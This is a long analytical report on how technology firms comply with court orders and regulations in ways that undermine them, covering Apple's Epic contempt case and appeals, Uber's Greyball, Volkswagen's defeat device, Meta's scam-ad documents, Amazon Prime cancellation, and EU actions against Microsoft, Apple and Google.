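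Phillip Schiller, a senior executive who had sat through the whole trial and read the 180-page decision, doubted that the injunction allowed a commission. "Clearly I am not on team commission/fee," he wrote in June 2023. Luca Maestri, the chief financial officer, and Alex Roman, the vice-president of finance, wanted one, though neither had read the full decision. Another employee wrote in an email that the team had considered lower rates but struggled to justify them without seeming to devalue Apple's technology, and that a lower rate "just makes us less money". On 5 July, Cook decided in favour of a 27% commission, and the judge later wrote that he "chose poorly".

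The Analysis Group study is dated January 2024, six months after that decision. Apple says the consultants began work in spring 2023, and the slides for the July meeting do mention a report from them. Gonzalez Rogers nonetheless found that the study played no material part in the decision and called Apple's reliance on it "a sham". Roman had testified that Apple did not know what commission it would charge until the day it announced its terms. He also denied looking at what outside payment services would cost developers. Gonzalez Rogers found that he "outright lied under oath" and referred him and Apple to federal prosecutors to consider criminal contempt charges. Her finding came in a civil case and is not a perjury conviction.

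The judge held Apple in civil contempt for disobeying the injunction. Her order immediately barred Apple from charging any commission on purchases made through links that lead outside an app, and from imposing most restrictions on those links.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

Apple appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On 11 December 2025, the court upheld the contempt finding but reversed part of the remedy.

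In assessing the commission, the Ninth Circuit judges noted that "prohibit", the injunction's main verb, can mean "severely hinder" as well as forbid, according to a standard legal dictionary. They compared Apple to Maryland, whose tax on the Bank of the United States the Supreme Court struck down in 1819 on the ground that a power to tax is a power to destroy. They reasoned that a commission high enough to stop any rational developer from offering links had the same effect as a ban. In a footnote, however, they acknowledged that "the text of the Injunction does not address commissions at all" and based the ban on prohibitive commissions on the injunction's spirit.

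The court divided the link restrictions into two groups. The invisible button and the five templates violated the text of the order, because the injunction separately protected buttons, links and other calls to action, and Apple had in effect allowed only links. The court was willing to assume that the other restrictions, including the warning page, complied with the text. It still upheld contempt for them because Apple had designed them to defeat the order.

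The test for civil contempt is mostly objective, so a sincere but unreasonable reading of an order is no defence. The court explained that Apple's motives still mattered because there is a narrow exception for a party that acts in good faith on a reasonable reading. The judges thought Apple's reading was unreasonable, and added that the evidence of bad faith would have defeated the defence anyway. Apple objected that the trial judge had punished it for choosing the option that was best for its shareholders. The court answered that she had instead found that Apple considered at every step whether it would be complying, and each time chose revenue over compliance.

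Apple won its challenge to the permanent ban on all commissions. Civil contempt may compensate the other side or pressure the offender into obeying, but a court that wants to punish must use criminal procedure, which has stronger protections. The ban did not compensate Epic, and it did not work as pressure to obey because Apple could not end it by offering a reasonable rate. The Ninth Circuit sent the question of commissions back to Gonzalez Rogers. It suggested that Apple might recover the costs genuinely necessary for handling links and some payment for the intellectual property directly involved, but should charge nothing until she had approved a fee. It also let Apple stop developers from making their own payment links more prominent than Apple's.

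This outcome partly supports Apple's claim that it followed the text of the injunction. Its managers had written in 2021 that the judge's decision allowed a commission, and the appeal court agreed that the injunction did not forbid every commission. But this does not justify the rate Apple chose, at which it expected almost nobody to use the links.

### The letter and the spirit of a court order

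On 30 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. Its order, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), limits the appeal to one question. The justices will decide whether a court may hold a party in civil contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the injunction does not mention the conduct, or whether the injunction must clearly and unambiguously forbid that precise conduct. They declined to consider Apple's other argument, that the injunction should not protect developers who had not sued.

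Apple mainly argues that it lacked fair notice. Contempt is a severe sanction, and the judge who issued the order also identifies the offence, tries it and sets the penalty. Federal procedure therefore requires injunctions to describe in reasonable detail what they forbid, and the Supreme Court has held that people are entitled to explicit notice before a court can hold them in contempt. The injunction closely copied the wording of Apple's old guideline, which Apple deleted. In Apple's view, if the result was inadequate, the judge could have amended her order for the future. Apple also argues that the violation she found in 2021 was about information, and that a commission hides nothing from customers. The Ninth Circuit answered that a prohibitive commission keeps developers from offering links at all, so customers never see the alternatives.

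Epic Games argues that the question misdescribes the case, because the injunction forbade "prohibiting" steering and a fee high enough to make steering unprofitable prohibits it. Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had violated the injunction's literal text as well as its spirit, and in Epic's view the Ninth Circuit agreed. Apple (2026) answered that Epic had conceded the point by accepting that the injunction "did not expressly address the precise manner" of the violation. Both sides can quote the Ninth Circuit, which based its conclusion on the meaning of "prohibit" in one passage and on the injunction's spirit in another.

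Much of the disagreement is about how specific a ban has to be. A sign that forbids blocking a doorway does not list parked cars, but few people would feel misled if someone enforced it against one. Epic sees the 27% commission as another way of blocking the door, while Apple sees it as more like an entrance fee, which the sign does not cover. The fee analogy works for a moderate charge but becomes weaker as the charge approaches a level that nobody will pay.

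Apple says the federal appeals courts are split, with the First, Second, Third and Fifth Circuits looking only at the words of an order and the Ninth also enforcing its spirit. Its most striking example is *Hornbeck*, a 2013 Fifth Circuit decision. A judge had blocked the federal government's temporary ban on offshore drilling, and the Interior Department quickly issued a new ban with the same scope and substance. The Fifth Circuit held that this was not contempt because the judge's order, as written, did not forbid a new ban. In the leading Ninth Circuit case, a court had ordered the anti-whaling group Sea Shepherd to keep away from whaling ships, and the group transferred assets to a separate entity that could carry on the campaign. The Ninth Circuit ruled that this was contempt.

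Epic denies that there is a real conflict, and the history of the "spirit" rule gives Epic some support. The Ninth Circuit took the rule's wording from a 1942 decision of the Second Circuit, one of the courts that Apple places on the other side. Both parties also have to address *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949), in which the Supreme Court refused to excuse an employer merely because the order had not named its particular scheme, since the employer could then invent a new scheme after every ruling. Apple says *McComb* does not apply because the injunction in that case expressly covered any practice that violated a federal labour law. The injunction against Apple had no such general clause.

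Several technology trade groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (2026) and NetChoice, filed a brief supporting Apple. The US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, took neither side but rejected the "spirit" standard, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026). The government has its own interest in the standard because it is often the target of injunctions, as it was in *Hornbeck*.

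Thirty-two states and the District of Columbia, led by Utah, support Epic. They argue that companies could otherwise reproduce a banned practice by slightly different means, according to IANS's *32 US states back Epic in Supreme Court fight* (2026). If the justices change the standard, the states want the lower courts to reconsider the case rather than simply clear Apple. Levytam's *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (2026) reports that Spotify and Microsoft, which would both gain from cheaper links, also support Epic.

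Apple argues in its main Supreme Court brief that a court should not punish it for violating an order's spirit, according to Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*. Epic responded in November that Apple's standard would produce "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole", with judges forbidding one workaround after another, according to Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*. As of early December 2026, oral argument is scheduled for 11 January 2027.

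Meanwhile the question of the commission went back to Gonzalez Rogers, who refused to wait for the Supreme Court. In its *Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Lower-Court Proceedings* (2026), Apple asked the Court to pause the proceedings. Law360's *Apple Gets Brief Pause In App Store Case From High Court* reports that Apple won a stay that August. The stay lasted about a day, and Apple then proposed a commission of 15%, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. In the $100 example, a developer paying 15% would keep $80 from a link-out purchase, $10 more than from an in-app sale. Apple made the offer under pressure from the courts, so it is not an admission that 27% was unjustified.

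A Supreme Court win would not necessarily end Apple's obligations. The justices could adopt a strict standard and still find that the word "prohibiting" covers a prohibitive fee. The contempt findings on buttons and templates rest on the order's wording, although Apple disputes those too. Gonzalez Rogers could also amend the injunction, as Apple concedes. A win would mainly change when a firm can be held in contempt for exploiting a gap in an order. Under Apple's rule, a judge who found a workaround could forbid it from then on but could not hold the firm in contempt for having used it already. The Ninth Circuit's rule puts a firm at risk of contempt from the start if it designs its conduct to defeat an order.

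Apple's strategy may have been profitable despite the threat of contempt. The six restrictions in the April 2025 order applied only to future conduct and did not require Apple to repay what it had earned while its terms were in force. The Ninth Circuit doubted that any sanction could compensate Epic, because nobody can count the links developers would have offered or the purchases customers would have made. The ban on commissions later cost Apple money, but the record contains no figure for comparing that loss with the revenue Apple had protected.

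### Evidence of intent

Anyone could tell from Apple's January 2024 terms that linking out was a bad deal, but not why Apple had chosen those terms. Apple might have underestimated processing costs, believed a consultant's valuation, or worried about fraud on outside websites. The internal record rules out the first explanation, because Apple had the cost figures, and greatly weakens the second, because Apple made its decision before the consultant's study was finished. It also shows that Apple had a less restrictive option and knew roughly what that option would cost. Public terms and prices cannot reveal what a firm expected or which alternatives it rejected.

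The record still has limits. Apple continues to deny acting in bad faith and says it tried carefully to comply while meeting its duties to shareholders. Most of the quotations come from a ruling by a judge who had concluded that Apple misled her, though the Ninth Circuit reviewed her bad-faith findings for clear error and saw none. "Apple's intent" is also a simplification, because Schiller objected and Cook had to settle the matter. The documents are strongest on the commission, where several meetings, the revenue estimates and the final decision are consistent with one another.

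Such records are rare because many things have to happen first. Epic had won an injunction, which gave the judge an order to enforce, and it could afford years of litigation. Apple argued that Epic had to prove a lack of good-faith effort, which made Apple's motives part of the case and helped open its files. The judge then had to distrust the testimony enough to demand every relevant document, and the court had to review tens of thousands of privilege claims. Courts in the Ninth Circuit protect a document that mixes legal and business advice only if its primary purpose is legal. Apple's presentations failed that test because they were mostly about revenue. Other firms could learn from this and route more of their analysis through lawyers or write less of it down.

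The evidence also existed only because Apple's managers left a candid record, even though they knew a judge was watching their compliance. A regulator that relies on a firm's own account of its compliance will usually see only something like the notice Apple filed in January 2024, which omitted the two proposals and the revenue estimates.

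## Leaked documents and systems that treat inspectors differently

Few disputes between firms and regulators lead to court-ordered disclosure like Apple's. Without it, outsiders learn what a firm intended when employees leak documents, and sometimes learn what its product actually does by testing it.

### Greyball and Volkswagen

In March 2017 The New York Times, relying on documents and on current and former employees, reported that Uber had used a software tool called Greyball to keep officials from catching its drivers. Many cities required a permit to run a taxi service, and Uber had started in some of them without one. Enforcement officers posed as customers and ordered rides to collect evidence. Uber used the data it held on its users to guess which of them were officials, then showed those people a version of the app with imaginary cars or none at all. It did this in Portland, Oregon,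 in late 2014, more than two years before the newspaper's report.

Uber first defended Greyball as a way to refuse rides to people who broke its terms of service, including opponents who helped officials set up stings. Within days it promised to stop using the tool against regulators. Portland's inquiry confirmed that Uber had used it on the city's officers. The US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation but apparently brought no charges over the tool.

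From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the laboratory emissions test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. American law limited the nitrogen oxides that a diesel car could emit and banned software that weakened the controls outside the test. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, used portable instruments to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted up to 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted in September 2015 that it had cheated on the tests. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

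Both cases are concealment rather than hostile compliance, because Uber and Volkswagen broke the underlying rules and depended on regulators not knowing about the software. Volkswagen's deception was easier for outsiders to find, because anyone with the right instruments can measure a car's exhaust. An app can send each user different information, so an outsider would need to compare many accounts and know which ones Uber had marked.

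### Meta's clean-up of its ad library

Meta's response to Japanese concern about scam advertisements is harder to classify. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described it on 31 December 2025 in a series based on internal Meta documents from the previous four years. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the series, which won a prize for beat reporting. Carrier Management (2025) also carried the December story.

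In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Japanese officials were judging its performance by searching the Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams there, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the suspicious advertisements they found. Staff wrote that they wanted to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Eventually they found fewer than 100 scams a week, and none in the last four days. A legislator from the ruling party praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rule, though the documents do not prove that the clean-up was the reason.

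Meta replied, reasonably, that this was not misleading, because an advertisement deleted from the library also disappears from its platforms. Unlike Uber, which showed officials a false picture, Meta showed them the same library as everyone else, and the scams it deleted could do no more harm. But the clean-up made the officials' searches a poor sample. Suppose 10,000 scams are running and staff delete the 500 that the usual searches turn up. Officials would see scams fall by 100% when the real fall was 5%. The true decline in Japan may have been much larger than 5%, because Meta also carried out a broader crackdown there. Still, an outcome check like the one in He's simulation would fail if firms knew where the regulator would look.

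Japan had no general verification rule, and Meta was trying to prevent one. It was therefore neither hiding a breach of such a rule nor complying with one in a hostile way. The episode still resembles hostile compliance because Meta met the regulator's test in a way that undermined the test's purpose.

Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries and added the tactic to what staff called a "general global playbook". Under the playbook, Meta would promise voluntary verification a year before an expected law and ask for time to let it work. After six months, it would verify only "new and risky" advertisers. If the government still made verification compulsory, Meta would ask for an extension. In the deterrence model, each step adds months of profit. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

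The documents also contain the kind of figures used in the model. In November 2024, staff estimated that scam advertisements with a higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement over them would cost. Another document included a forecast of penalties of up to $1 billion, which Meta would earn back from those advertisements in less than two months. Staff estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue ($7.9 billion on 2024 sales). According to one document, leadership decided to act only in response to impending regulation, but Stone said that this was not company policy.

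In Taiwan, the same calculation favored compliance. After Meta had asked for more time and then failed to satisfy the government, regulators told it in 2024 to verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied before the deadline. By Meta's count, about $342 million of its annual advertising sales there came from ads that broke its rules on deception or banned products. It would have taken 1,900 fines to equal that revenue.

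Taiwan's digital ministry later reported that investment scam advertisements had fallen by 96%. Verification was probably only part of the cause, since Taiwan had also begun scanning advertisements with its own AI system and taking reports from the public. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29%. Some of the harm moved abroad, because Meta's systems showed the blocked advertisements more often to users in other countries.

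Meta's advertising policies also had a gap between letter and spirit, which Meta could have closed at any time because it writes them. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies and that the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The examples included fake concert tickets and job offers from people posing as large technology companies.

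After the reporting, two US senators called for investigations, and the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act. The Commission said that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements, and that the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It suggested remedies including advertiser verification, which the playbook was meant to delay.

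It is unclear how much the leak contributed. The Commission had opened its proceedings in April 2024, 19 months before the first Reuters story in the series. Its announcement lists public evidence, Meta's answers and complaints passed on by Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, but does not mention the leaked documents or the Ad Library. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding and said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of annual worldwide revenue. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion, compared with the $1 billion in Meta's planning document.

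### Cancelling Amazon Prime

American law requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the terms, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. Amazon let Prime members cancel online, and anyone who tried could see the process. On a computer, it took at least six clicks. The "End Membership" button opened the first of three pages of reminders, discounts and warnings, and only one of the five options on the last page ended the membership immediately. On a phone, the process had eight pages.

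Amazon's internal name for this process was Iliad, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. In March 2022, Insider obtained internal documents showing that cancellations had fallen by 14% after Amazon introduced the process, according to Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*. The Federal Trade Commission had formally demanded information from Amazon a year before the leak, and it sued in June 2023.

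The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) adds evidence about motive. It alleges that Amazon measured the success of Iliad by how many cancellations it prevented. In December 2020 a group of designers and researchers proposed clearer pages and warned that some customers left the process wrongly believing they had cancelled. A later memo, which two executives approved, advised against making sign-up clearer all at once because of the "shock to business performance". Neil Lindsay, then the senior executive in charge of Prime, mentioned press attention and the risk of regulatory action abroad. He asked how Amazon could make Prime easy to join and "not unduly difficult to unsubscribe" from, which is a lower standard than the "simple" process the law requires.

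The agency also accused Amazon of marking ordinary business discussions as legally privileged, which delayed the agency's access to them. One employee had written that "clarity is a P&C topic", meaning privileged and confidential. Apple's privilege claims had similarly slowed the Epic case.

Amazon Prime's cancellation process is a plausible case of hostile compliance, because Amazon offered a method that worked and could argue about what "simple" means. In May 2024 the court refused to dismiss the FTC's case and held that cancelling must be no more complicated than signing up, as Morton reports in *FTC Takes Aim At Amazon Prime Subscription & Cancellation Practices*. Amazon planned to argue that the FTC's definition of dark patterns was vague and unworkable. In the other half of the case, the FTC accused Amazon of ordinary deception for enrolling people without their consent.

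Amazon settled in September 2025, two days after opening arguments began, so no jury decided whether Iliad met the legal standard. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to let customers cancel easily by the same method they had used to join. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or obstructed cancellation had affected 35 million people. Amazon and its executives admitted no guilt, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), and the company said it works hard to make joining and leaving simple.

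The settlement came four and a half years after the agency's first demand for information. Prime fees bring in $25 billion a year, so the total equaled about five weeks of fees. That comparison cannot show whether Iliad earned Amazon more than the settlement cost, because many of those fees came from people who wanted the service. Amazon had simplified cancellation for at least some American customers in April 2023, shortly before the lawsuit.

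### Channels for insiders

An employee who sees such conduct can report it to a regulator instead of a journalist. In April 2024 the European Commission opened online whistleblower tools for the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. Insiders can send memos, emails, internal data and other documents in any official EU language. They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through the system, which helps because a single email is rarely clear without context.

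The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects workers from retaliation when they report breaches of the laws it covers, and the Digital Markets Act expressly extends that protection to reports of breaches of the act. To be protected when they go to the press, workers usually have to report to the authorities first and wait for a response, unless there is an urgent danger to the public or good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up. Someone who gives documents straight to a newspaper may therefore lose the protection they would have had if they had gone to the Commission.

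American law offers whistleblowers money, but only for reports on some subjects. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties in successful cases worth more than $1 million. Because the agency's job is to protect investors, an insider at a technology company has to present harm to users as a deception of shareholders. Frances Haugen did this in 2021, when she filed complaints with the agency and gave Facebook's internal research to The Wall Street Journal. Some AI laws have since added their own whistleblower protections.

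Regulators have good reason to keep tips secret, but this makes reporting channels hard to evaluate. Investigators may use a tip to choose which documents to demand without mentioning it in the decision, so a leak to the press will look more influential than a successful report to an authority.

### How leaks distort the picture

Stone said that the documents Reuters had seen "present a selective view". Every leak is selective, since employees can copy only what they can access and are likely to choose what seems most damning. Reuters partly corrected for this by including documents in which Meta set targets for reducing scams and managers praised staff for progress. It also reported Meta's objection that the best-known estimate in the documents, that about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue would come from scams and banned goods, was "rough and overly-inclusive". Meta said the true figure was lower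 but declined to provide it, which weakens any claim that it was misrepresented.

The people who write leaked documents have their own purposes. Safety staff who want a larger budget have reason to stress the scale of a problem, while lobbyists may exaggerate their success. One Meta lobbyist credited "skillful negotiations" for weaker anti-scam measures in Hong Kong, but the regulators there said they had no power to require advertiser verification. Leaked documents can also omit the reasons for an important decision. Meta's policy staff planned to announce verification of all advertisers in 2025, but leadership cancelled the plan, and the documents do not explain why.

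Large companies are overrepresented in leaks because they have more employees who might leak, write more down and interest more readers. A small advertising broker could do the same things for years without attracting a reporter. Resentful employees are also more likely to leak, since contented ones have little reason to risk their careers, and staff may not think to report conduct they regard as normal. Dramatic details get the most attention. When the FTC announced the Amazon settlement, it quoted an internal description of unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". The phrase is memorable, but it doesn't help estimate how many companies make cancellation difficult.

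Leaks cannot show how common hostile compliance is. They probably also make concealment look more common relative to hostile compliance than it is. An insider can expose a secret tool like Greyball, but when a company interprets a reporting duty narrowly, that interpretation may already be on its website, so an insider could reveal only the motive. Managers may also keep sensitive discussions out of writing. When an Amazon manager raised concerns about Prime sign-ups in a long email chain, a vice-president replied that it was "not appropriate to have this conversation over email".

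## Decisions under competition rules: Microsoft, Apple and Google

A regulator's decision usually reveals less about a firm's motives than a leaked email does, but it records when a duty began, what the firm offered, why the regulator rejected the offer and sometimes when the conduct changed. Among technology firms, Microsoft has the longest such record in Europe.

### Microsoft's European remedies

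In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for abusing the dominance of Windows. It ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player, so that PC makers could install a rival one. Microsoft also had to give makers of competing server software, on reasonable terms, the technical information their products needed to work with Windows.

Microsoft wanted to call the stripped-down version "Windows XP Reduced Media Edition". The Commission objected that the name would put buyers off, and they settled on Windows XP N. It went on sale in 2005 at the same price as full Windows, which Microsoft could still sell. By Microsoft's own count, distributors and retailers had bought about 1,800 copies by April 2006, about 0.005% of European sales of Windows XP. Microsoft had complied with the order, but almost nobody benefited. The proposed name suggests that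 Microsoft did not want the product to sell, but the Commission also designed a remedy that let Microsoft charge the same price for a version with fewer features.

The dispute over technical information lasted longer. Neil Barrett, a computer scientist whom the Commission had chosen from Microsoft's list of candidates, called the first documentation "totally unfit" for its purpose. In July 2006 the Commission imposed a penalty of €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days. The price was a separate problem. Microsoft at first asked for 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue for the information without any patents, so a competitor with €100 million in annual sales would have paid almost €3 million a year. In October 2007, a month after losing its main court case, Microsoft replaced that royalty with a single payment of €10,000.

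In February 2008 the Commission added a penalty of €899 million for the 488 days on which Microsoft had charged too much. Microsoft argued that the Commission should have told it what price was reasonable before penalising it. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, rejected that argument in 2012 but reduced the penalty by about 4%, to €860 million, because the Commission had for a time accepted one of Microsoft's restrictions on open-source developers.

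Microsoft's third failure was an ordinary breach. It promised in 2009, to settle a case about Internet Explorer, that it would show European Windows users a screen offering rival browsers. An update to Windows 7 left the screen out, and about 15 million users did not see it between May 2011 and July 2012. Microsoft blamed a technical error and apologised, and the Commission fined it €561 million in March 2013. Anyone who installed the update could have noticed that the screen was missing, but the Commission took more than a year to find out, partly because it relied on Microsoft's reports. In one of them, from December 2011, Microsoft said it was complying.

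### Apple's fees in the Netherlands and South Korea

In August 2021 the Dutch competition authority ordered Apple to let dating apps in the Netherlands use other payment systems and tell customers about them. Apple had until 15 January 2022, after which it would owe €5 million for each week it failed to comply, up to €50 million.

Apple said it would allow other payment systems, but only for developers who built a separate version of their app for the Dutch store. In February it set a commission of 27% on those purchases. The authority called the separate app an unreasonable condition, and Apple's weekly penalty payments reached their maximum total in late March. Apple then dropped the condition, and in June the authority accepted its revised terms. Apple kept the 27% commission and later used the same rate in its response to the American injunction.

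The maximum payment equalled about five hours of Apple's worldwide profit at the time. But Dutch dating apps were a tiny market, and Apple probably earned less than €5 million a week from them. If so, the payments exceeded what Apple earned there, and its resistance makes more sense as an effort to avoid setting a precedent for larger countries. A Rotterdam court upheld the authority's decision and the payments in June 2025, more than three years after Apple had changed its conduct, and Apple said it would appeal.

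South Korea passed a law in August 2021 that barred large app stores from forcing developers to use a particular payment system. Google allowed alternatives but cut its commission by only 4 percentage points, and Apple set a rate of 26% in June 2022. With payment processing at 5%, a developer would keep $69 of a $100 sale, compared with $70 through the store's own system. The law did not mention fees, the same gap that Apple later used in California. In October 2023 the Korean regulator proposed fining the two companies a total of 68 billion won, about $50 million, but it had not finalized the fines by the summer of 2025.

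### What the Digital Markets Act changed

Under the Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, gatekeepers must be able to show that their compliance measures achieve the act's objectives. The act's anti-circumvention clause covers contracts, prices, technical design and screen layout. It also forbids gatekeepers from worsening their service for people who use their rights under the act, or making those rights unduly difficult to use.

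Gatekeepers must appoint compliance officers and publish a version of their compliance reports every year. If a duty is unclear, the Commission can open specification proceedings and set out within six months what a gatekeeper must do. A gatekeeper can also request these proceedings. Fines can reach 10% of annual worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. Periodic penalty payments can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a firm disobeys a decision.

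The reports have been a weak part of the system. *Selective Confusion* (Picht, Nenadic and colleagues) notes that the public version of Apple's first report was 12 pages long and that of its 2025 report 240. Some of the people interviewed for *The Anatomy of the DMA Process* (Feasey, Monti and de Streel, 2026) said that most of the first public reports did not meet the Commission's template and that nothing happened as a result. A defective report cannot by itself support a finding of non-compliance, so inadequate disclosure carries little risk for a firm.

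Feasey and his co-authors interviewed 21 organisations between September 2024 and February 2025, including three gatekeepers and 14 businesses that depend on gatekeepers' services. They found that most of the work took place in informal talks that the act does not mention. For instance, the Commission held more than ten meetings with Apple and asked it for monthly reports before opening specification proceedings against it. Talks can be quicker than formal cases and help a regulator that knows less about the products than the firms do. But a firm that expects no penalty until the talks break down can make one change at a time, each at the last moment.

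The gatekeepers complained that the Commission would not tell them whether a proposed measure was acceptable. Feasey and colleagues offer several explanations. Commission staff came partly from competition enforcement, where officials tend to reject inadequate offers until a good one arrives. Staff may also have feared that if they approved a measure before they had enough information, the firm would use that approval against them in court. Many business users thought the duties were clear enough, but complained that they gave the Commission evidence and never learned what it did with it. Some also feared retaliation from the gatekeepers.

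The researchers recommend that the Commission give gatekeepers clearer guidance in return for evidence from trials. A gatekeeper seeking approval for a design would have to show how users and competitors responded to it. This would work like the outcome check in He's simulation, except that the gatekeeper would run many of the trials. The sample is small, and the interviews took place before the first fines. The study grew out of a project at CERRE, a research centre that receives money from both gatekeepers and their business users.

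### Apple's terms under the act

The act's anti-steering provision requires a gatekeeper to let developers promote offers to customers "free of charge" and make contracts with them outside its platform. Apple announced its terms in January 2024, six weeks before the deadline. Developers could keep the old terms, with a commission of up to 30% and no links to outside offers. To use links or rival app stores, they had to accept new terms with a commission of up to 17% and a "core technology fee" of €0.50 a year for each installation above the first million.

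The installation fee made the new terms risky for developers of popular apps that earned little. A developer whose app had 5 million installations a year would owe €2 million, even if few users ever bought anything. Apple said fewer than 1% of developers would pay the fee. After criticism, it exempted developers with no revenue and gave small businesses three years before they had to pay.

The Commission opened an investigation in March 2024 and published its preliminary findings that June. It objected that developers could not show outside prices in their apps and could link to outside websites only under restrictive conditions. It accepted that Apple could charge for helping a developer find a new customer, but thought Apple's fees went beyond that. Apple was charging for every purchase made within seven days of a user following a link, the same period it used in the United States.

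Apple changed the terms in August 2024, relaxing the limits on links and splitting its commission into a charge for finding the customer and a charge for its store's services. In April 2025 the Commission still fined it €500 million and gave it 60 days to remove the remaining restrictions. Apple introduced a third set of terms on 26 June 2025, when the deadline expired.

The effect on a large developer can be calculated for a €100 sale to a new customer, with payment processing at 5%.

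| Terms | Apple's charge | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| In-app purchase at the standard rate | €30, including processing | €70 |
| Link-out, January 2024 | €17 and the installation fee | €78 less the installation fee |
| Link-out, August 2024, without the installation fee | €25 | €70 |
| Link-out, August 2024, with the installation fee | €15 and the installation fee | €80 less the installation fee |
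| Link-out, June 2025, full store services | €20 | €75 |
| Link-out, June 2025, basic store services | €12 | €83 |

Under the August 2024 terms, a developer that avoided the installation fee would have earned nothing extra from a link, even if every customer had completed the purchase. Apple's US terms had the same effect. The June 2025 terms were the first to make links worthwhile without an installation fee, but the cheapest option excluded store features such as automatic updates.

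Revising a fee after each objection is consistent with a firm looking for the least it can offer, but also with a firm trying to find an acceptable price when the regulator would not name one. Unlike Apple's internal documents in the California case, the European record does not show which explanation is correct.

On the day of the €500 million decision, the Commission closed a separate case about browser choice without a fine because Apple, after talks with the Commission, had redesigned its browser choice screens and made more of its own apps removable. It also issued a preliminary finding against Apple's terms for rival app stores, including the installation fee. Apple challenged the fine in the General Court in July 2025 and said it had changed its terms only to avoid daily penalties.

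### The 2026 decisions against Google

In 2017, the Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, seven years after opening the investigation. The Digital Markets Act introduced a general ban on such favouring, so the Commission no longer had to prove dominance and harm in each market. The act's duties began to apply to Google's search engine and app store in March 2024.

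Google made more than 20 changes to European search results in November 2024. It also tested a plain list of "ten blue links" for hotel searches in Germany, Belgium and Estonia. The European Commission was not satisfied, and on 23 July 2026 it issued two decisions. The first fined Google €460 million because, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), it still gave its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results better positions and richer displays than competitors' results. The second fined Google €430 million over Google Play, where it restricted how developers could promote outside offers and charged too much, for too long, when customers followed those offers.

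Together the fines exceeded the €700 million that Apple and Meta were fined in April 2025 in the first penalties under the act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). But they came to only about 0.22% of Google's turnover, according to an EU official quoted by PPC Land (2026). That percentage implies annual turnover of roughly €400 billion, so the maximum periodic penalty would be about €55 million a day. At that rate, Google would have owed more in periodic penalties than the two fines combined within 17 days of missing the 21 September deadline.

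Google changed its search pages on 8 September. According to *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* (Foo), one specialised search service now appears at the top, followed by two more with fewer details. A row of hotels, airlines or restaurants comes below them, without features such as real-time prices. Google called this the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's 29-year history. Engadget's summary, *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines* (Washenko, 2026), invited readers to look up "malicious compliance" on DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine.

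Whether that label fits depends on whether Google had to remove the features. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said in July that compliance forced the company to remove them. The Commission's order requires Google to treat competing services fairly but does not require it to remove anything. Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer who specialises in cases under the act, had answered the same argument in 2025, saying that Google chose to demote direct links to hotels and airlines so that it could set those businesses against comparison sites and then blame the law.

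Both sides can point to people who were harmed. Google cited a survey of 5,000 European consumers in which 60% said they had to search longer than before the act. Mirai, which provides booking technology to hotels, found that hotels in the regions covered by the act lost 30% of their clicks and 36% of their direct bookings compared with other markets. These figures are evidence that Google's earlier changes did harm, but they do not show that another design would have done less. Google says it tested the new pages with millions of users and found widespread dissatisfaction. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that every figure behind the warning about the new pages came from Google.

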